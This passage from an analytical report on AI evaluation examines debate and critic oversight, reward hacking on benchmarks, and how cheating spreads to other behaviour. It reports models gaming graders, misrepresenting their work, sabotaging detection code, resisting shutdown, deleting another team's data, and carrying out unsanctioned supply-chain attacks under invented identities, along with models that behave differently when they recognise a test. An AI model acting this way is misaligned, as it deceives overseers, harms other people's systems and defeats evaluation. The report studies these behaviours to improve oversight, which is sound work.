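The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made the judge less accurate when one model argued alone but more accurate when two argued against each other, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. An opponent can also point out when a real quotation is misleading, which a judge who hasn't read the story would struggle to notice alone.

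These results depend on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a model could invent a different story in which its answer was right. Also, the judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't see the text, whereas on harder problems a judge may see everything and still not understand it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. Even on the reading tasks, judges did better with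 the article than with a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it believed. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed would therefore be 84% accurate but would accept all of the consultant's mistakes. The real judges came close to this, since they were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued the other side, they caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

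Later studies help explain the mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of judges and debaters. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources. The main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is that people may also gain more from debate than weak models do.

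Training models to win debates can bring back the original problem, because the models can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less exploitation in debate training than in ordinary training on a model judge's verdicts, though debate training took more steps to reach its best accuracy. The paper still predicts that debaters will end up hacking the judge unless the rules restrict them.

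Debate also relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, language models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. The truth had an advantage only when people were already confident of it. These conversations were one-sided, so the results don't contradict those of Khan and colleagues, but they suggest that much of debate's benefit comes from having an opponent.

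### Critics and verifiers

A critic is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's work and explains them to the judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that the function checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would pass too.

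To train and test the critic, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes ChatGPT made on its own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

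The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false reports. A judge who believes a false report will reject good work, so a critic can lower both the false positive rate and the share of right answers accepted. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a judge that is hard to fool. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. They repeated the process, each time training a new verifier on the earlier solutions, including the sneaky ones.

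Over several rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in initial training, no attacks succeeded after the first round. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable for several rounds. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

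The method also kept the helpful prover's solutions readable. When the researchers rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check them made more mistakes. When the researchers trained the prover with the verifier, people could check its solutions about as well as before any training. This prover solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for right answers. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but that finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

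Researchers need tasks with known answers to show that any of these methods work. Without an answer key, they can measure how often a judge approves an answer but not how often the judge is right, and a successful exploit also raises approval. Khan and colleagues had the key to a reading test. McAleese and colleagues made their own by inserting bugs, and Kirchner and colleagues needed one even for training, because the rewards depended on whether each solution was correct.

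People most need help with work that has no answer key, such as new research, so using these methods there assumes that their accuracy carries over. Evaluators can partly check this by planting known errors in real work, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In the CriticGPT study, for example, people had more trouble spotting the inserted bugs than ChatGPT's own.

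### A worked report

Kouremetis's results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how an evaluator could report a score when some of the passes involved cheating. The model attempted the 23 Cybench challenges once with each prompt:

| | First run, no rule | Rerun, standard prompt | Rerun, severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passes | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Exploited passes | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures | 4 | 3 | 9 |
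| Share solved | 35% to 83% | 87% | 61% |

The first run alone gives a wide range for the model's honest solve rate. The rate is 35% if the model could have solved none of the exploited challenges honestly, and 83% if it could have solved all of them. The model also tried to cheat in all four failures, so they don't show what it could have done honestly either.

The reruns narrow this considerably. In the first run, the model passed 11 of the 23 challenges by exploiting them. In the rerun with the standard prompt, it solved 20 cleanly. At most 12 of those could be challenges it hadn't exploited before, so at least eight were among the 11 it had. For that rerun, q was therefore at least 8/11, or about 0.73, and counting exploited passes as failures would have badly understated the model's ability.

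When told not to cheat, Opus 4.8 solved 61% of the challenges in one rerun and 87% in the other, an average of 74%. The gap of six challenges is slightly more than the four or so that chance would usually explain. The severe prompt may have discouraged some legitimate work, which would make 61% too low. The web was still available in both reruns, so 87% is too high if the audit missed any cheating.

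The same method gives a very different result for Grok 4.20. In the first run, it had two genuine and three exploited passes, giving a range of 9% to 22%. In the second, with the severe prompt, it had one genuine and three exploited passes, giving a range of 4% to 17%. There was no sign that cheating was hiding greater ability.

The most useful next step for Opus 4.8 would be to run the 11 challenges it exploited and the eight it solved honestly several times without web access. If it solved the exploited challenges nearly as often as the other eight, its true score would be near the top of the range.

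## What does each kind of success predict?

Most people who use a test score want to know how the model will behave on work that has no grader. A genuine pass might predict useful work, and an exploited pass might predict more cheating or other misbehavior. Researchers have tested some of these predictions.

### What a genuine pass predicts

METR has twice checked whether a software project would accept code that passes tests. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects, and its code passed the developers' own tests on 38% of them. METR then reviewed the code by hand and judged that none of it was ready to add to the project. Claude had written too few tests or too little documentation, broken formatting rules, or produced code that would be hard to maintain. METR estimated that even the passing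 code needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task.

Eighteen tasks is a very small sample, and METR (2026) followed up with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects that the benchmark takes its tasks from. Roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged.

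Maintainers can be inconsistent and sometimes reject good work by people too, so METR used human-written changes as a baseline. If, in a hypothetical case, maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of an agent's, the agent's corrected rate would be 50%, because its changes were accepted half as often as work that should have been accepted. METR's finding that half of the passing changes would be rejected already includes this kind of correction. According to a summary on daily.dev, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

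The maintainers rejected changes for two kinds of reasons. Some changes didn't do what they were supposed to, or broke other parts of the program. The tests had accepted wrong answers, so these count toward the false positive rate. Other changes worked, but the code was poor. In those cases, passing the tests was correct evidence that the agent could fix the bug but, even without any cheating, misleading evidence that it could produce a change the project would use.

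On SWE-bench Verified, honest passes may well have misled people far more than exploited ones. CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3% of its logs for the benchmark, counting both looked-up code and gamed tests. If an agent scores 60% and maintainers would reject half of its passing changes, the score overstates its usable work by 30 points. CAISI and METR studied different sets of models, and CAISI's figure is a lower bound, but the difference is about a hundredfold, so the comparison would hold even if the estimates were off by a wide margin.

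The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do. Some of the rejected changes might have been accepted after one round of comments.

The study also covered agents from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so the proportion may be quite different for current models. It found weaker evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, which would widen the gap over time. Repeating the study on the same tasks wouldn't settle this, because a newer model may have seen the fixes in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the benchmark for that reason in February 2026.

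### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

When a model passes by exploiting the evaluation, the pass is often poor evidence of ability at the assigned task, but it could still be a warning about the model's conduct. Researchers have tested this in several experiments by teaching models to cheat and then looking at what else changed.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, collected about a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks. In each, the user explained how the answer would be scored, and the assistant exploited the scoring method instead of doing the task well. On a writing task, for example, the assistant might stuff the text with the words the scorer was counting. The researchers then trained several models to imitate the examples.

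The trained models also cheated on new kinds of task. When they could choose who graded their work, they tended to choose a grader who knew less. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, gave users dangerous advice, and tried to avoid being shut down. These behaviours had nothing to do with scoring, and none of the training examples contained them.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a method closer to how models usually learn to cheat than imitating written examples. They took a pretrained model and gave it documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the test program early with the signal that normally means success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew the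 model could exploit.

The model's other behaviour got worse at about the time it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about hiding its real goals. After standard safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic work, so testing it only in chat would not have revealed the problem.

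When the researchers told the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that training a model to do something it understands as wrong makes it more inclined to do other wrong things, and that with permission the model no longer understands cheating as wrong.

More recent work seems to agree with the main result. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

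These results still don't show that any model caught cheating on a benchmark is likely to sabotage its user's code, because the researchers induced a great deal of cheating in the models they studied. Every example in *School of Reward Hacks* was a hack, and Anthropic supplied the tricks and picked exploitable tasks. A developer who finds such a task in ordinary training would normally fix or remove it. Nobody knows how much cheating a model has to learn before the rest of its behaviour suffers, or whether a model that cheats in 1% of runs has learned anything comparable.

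The experiment with permission also suggests that two models could cheat equally often on a test but behave very differently elsewhere, because one learned that cheating was allowed and the other learned to cheat without permission. A transcript of the cheating may not show which model is which, so the evaluator would need to know how the developer trained them.

Cheating can spread between agents without training. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, then got a new problem with an empty record. On the new problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. Rejecting the cheat didn't fully prevent copying, as 34% of agents cheated when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

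When one agent passes a test by exploiting the evaluator and other agents can see how, that pass is a fairly good predictor of more exploited passes. This effect probably depends on what the agents have just read, so it may disappear when they start afresh. It suggests that testers should remove cheated solutions from a team's shared record, not just mark them wrong.

Comparisons between released models are less controlled but closer to what most users want to know. Among the public models METR had tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on a range of conduct tests. In coding tasks chosen to encourage dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool didn't work, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra.

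One would expect this if cheating and other misconduct go together. But these are only two models from one company, which changed many parts of its training between them and chose most of the tests.

### From tests to everyday use

OpenAI has a more direct method for predicting what a model will do in real work. It takes conversations in which its employees gave coding tasks to earlier models, removes the last turn, and has the new model produce it. Another language model simulates the tools' responses, so the new model can't damage anything real. A monitor then rates the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

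GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 0.25%, or one task in 400. Transformer points out that this small number counts only actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or inventing research results. OpenAI also reports in its system card that the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

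AISI had found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its runs, about 50 times the 0.25% figure. This doesn't show that the model behaves 50 times better in real work, because the two figures measure different behavior on different tasks. Hard-coding an answer to a minor coding task is cheating but might not be serious enough to reach OpenAI's level 3, while deleting someone's files would reach it even though it isn't an exploit. AISI's tasks are hard hacking challenges in which a single hidden flag proves success, whereas much everyday work offers no obvious loophole.

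In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Sol and Astra:

| Severity of misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Level 4 | None | None |

Levels 1 and 2 included reward hacking but also milder faults, such as overstating confidence, so the first row isn't a cheating rate. It suggests that smaller faults can be common in a model whose serious failures are rare. Sol had a level-3 failure in about one task in 740 and a smaller one in about one in five. For Astra, the figures were about one in 1,600 and one in seven.

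Sol's level-3 rate in September was about half of what OpenAI had reported in June. OpenAI had since gone from tracking six categories to eleven, which by itself should have raised the rate, so the tasks or the monitor had presumably changed in other ways. Comparing models within one replay is therefore safer than relying on either number alone, and a gap of 73 to 34 is too large to be chance.

Some of that gap could exist because OpenAI missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model mentioned being tested made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer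 level-3 flags. OpenAI warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose work differs from its employees'.

Users' complaints show that agents cheat outside tests, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from 2025 and 2026. A language model classed 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Overeagerness was far more common, with 1,566 reports. The reports are unverified, and the collection doesn't count the tasks that went well. The reports also leave out cheating that users didn't notice, which may be most of it.

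### Cheating rates by model

A test that covers many kinds of work might predict behaviour better than one based only on hacking or coding benchmarks. The security company Gray Swan included such a test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

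Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This count covers more than fooling an evaluator, since the agent did free up the space.

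| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates, out of 20, were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's models range from 8% to 63% in this table, so the developer alone doesn't reliably predict a model's rate. Differences this large are consistent with AISI's conclusion, as The Decoder reported it, that how often a model cheats depends on its training as well as its capability.

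These results could reasonably make a buyer more suspicious of a model at 60% than of one at 1%. Small differences are less useful. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have the same rate here, but on another benchmark under development, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

Those last two figures come from a short study that *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes as very tentative. The benchmark consists of honeypot tasks, which contain a deliberate loophole to test whether a model uses it. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of them, and two environments accounted for most of its 10% average.

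The study then took one honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. This result comes from a single honeypot, and both the honeypot and the wording were chosen because they seemed most revealing, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

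Without the line, Fable 5.2 looks considerably better than its predecessor. But it may sometimes have guessed that it was being tested, and behaved better on those runs. Suppose it guessed this in a share s of the runs without the line, and that guessing has the same effect as being told. If r is its cheating rate when it suspects nothing, then

34% = s · 7% + (1 − s) · r

If s is zero, r is 34%. If s is 40%, r is 52%, almost as high as Fable 5.1's rate. The apparent improvement between the two versions could therefore mean that the model became less willing to cheat, or mostly that it got better at recognising tests. The difference matters to users because their work presumably doesn't look like a test.

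Someone would have to measure s to find out. Anthropic has published a related figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

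The honeypots may also have missed some of what Fable 5.2 does. It cheated on a Terminal-Bench task with accidental flaws, and peralice found that it exploited weak graders and exaggerated its results about as much as Opus 5.5. The large improvement seemed to be limited to honeypots. In some runs marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 described its work so convincingly that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader, but the numbers in its description differed slightly from those in its code.

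Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* placed honeypots in four real codebases and gave models hidden goals. Models that recognised the test usually misbehaved less, but in some cases a model recognised the test and misbehaved anyway.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built a honeypot test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. Getting this flag required a real attack, comparable to solving one of the benchmark's easier problems.

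At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it hadn't built honeypots to train Astra for this test, though it had penalised cheating on other tasks, so the result is some evidence that Astra learned to avoid cheating in general. OpenAI adds that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges, and that the absence of attacks doesn't show that the model would respect every limit.

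AISI tested the same two models on similar work and got the opposite ranking. It simulated difficult hacking evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, to see whether the model would attack outside software projects. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a range of such behaviour, which was more common with Astra than with earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other systems rely on.

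*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented people to submit it. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or argued against security reviewers who had correctly identified the problem.

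Together with three other comparisons from OpenAI's system card, the results look like this:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: looked for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| OpenAI: level-3 misbehaviour in replayed tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

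Someone who had seen only the first four rows would probably have predicted that Astra would do better in the fifth as well.

A difference in skill may explain part of the reversal. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so it could get a higher rate even if it tried no more often. OpenAI's honeypot partly avoids this problem because it counts substantial attacks whether or not they worked.

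Astra may also have attacked because it thought the targets weren't real. It often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes noticed actual mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real software. AISI can't yet say how much this matters. Models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated, so a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated isn't much safer for real systems.

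Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that someone was measuring its behaviour, while Astra may have attacked more because it thought nobody could be harmed. Evaluators therefore can't correct for this by assuming that every test makes models look better than they are.

Clearer instructions also reduced attacks. AISI repeated the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, but told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's document reports a different set of AISI results, in which the behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 once the rules more explicitly disallowed internet access. Astra also often asked for permission. A human supervisor could have refused, but Astra received only an automated message telling it to use its judgement, which it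 sometimes treated as consent.

In general, a model's cheating rate is specific to the setting where it was measured. Changing the kind of loophole, the wording of the rules or the model's belief about whether it is being tested can change the rate severalfold and can reverse which of two models cheats more. A low rate on one honeypot is good evidence about very similar situations but rather weak evidence about others.

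### Gaps in the evidence

The best supported of these predictions is also the narrowest. METR tested it directly and found that when an agent from 2024 or 2025 passed a SWE-bench Verified task, maintainers would merge its work about half the time. Researchers have also shown directly that teaching a model to cheat can make it misbehave in other ways, and that agents are more likely to cheat on their next problem after seeing an accepted cheat.

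The evidence that test cheating predicts cheating in real use is only indirect. GPT-5.6 Sol had METR's highest cheating rate and also did worse than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's replays of real tasks, and Astra then improved on both the honeypot and the replays. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few models by one developer. A proper check would need to cover a dozen or more models from several companies and apply the same definition of cheating to their tests and their everyday work. Developers have the records of everyday work, so outside researchers would need their help.

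It is also unclear whether an ordinary model's passing one task through an exploit predicts how honest it will be elsewhere. The training experiments compare models that learned to cheat thoroughly with models that didn't. An evaluator usually has a model that cheated on a few tasks, say three out of a hundred, and no information about why.

The same uncertainty applies to skill at fooling judges. Some tricks do work on new judges. The small Llama model that praised its own refusals also fooled a judge it had never trained with, and Wen and colleagues' models learned from an automated reward and then fooled people. In both cases, though, the second judge shared a weakness with the first. Other tricks probably wouldn't transfer. Padding an answer with filler, for example, persuades some judges and puts others off. A model can also have the right idea and fail to carry it out, as happened in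 most of the BrowseComp runs that looked for an answer key.

None of these experiments tested whether a model that is good at fooling one judge is also good at fooling a judge with quite different weaknesses. To find out, researchers could train several models against one judge until they differ widely in how often they fool it. They could then measure how often new judges, including graders and people, accept each model's wrong answers, using only questions that every model gets wrong. If the models that fooled the first judge most often also fooled the others most often, success at fooling one judge would be evidence of a general skill. If the models' ranking with the first judge didn't predict their ranking with the others, each success would show little beyond a weakness in that judge.
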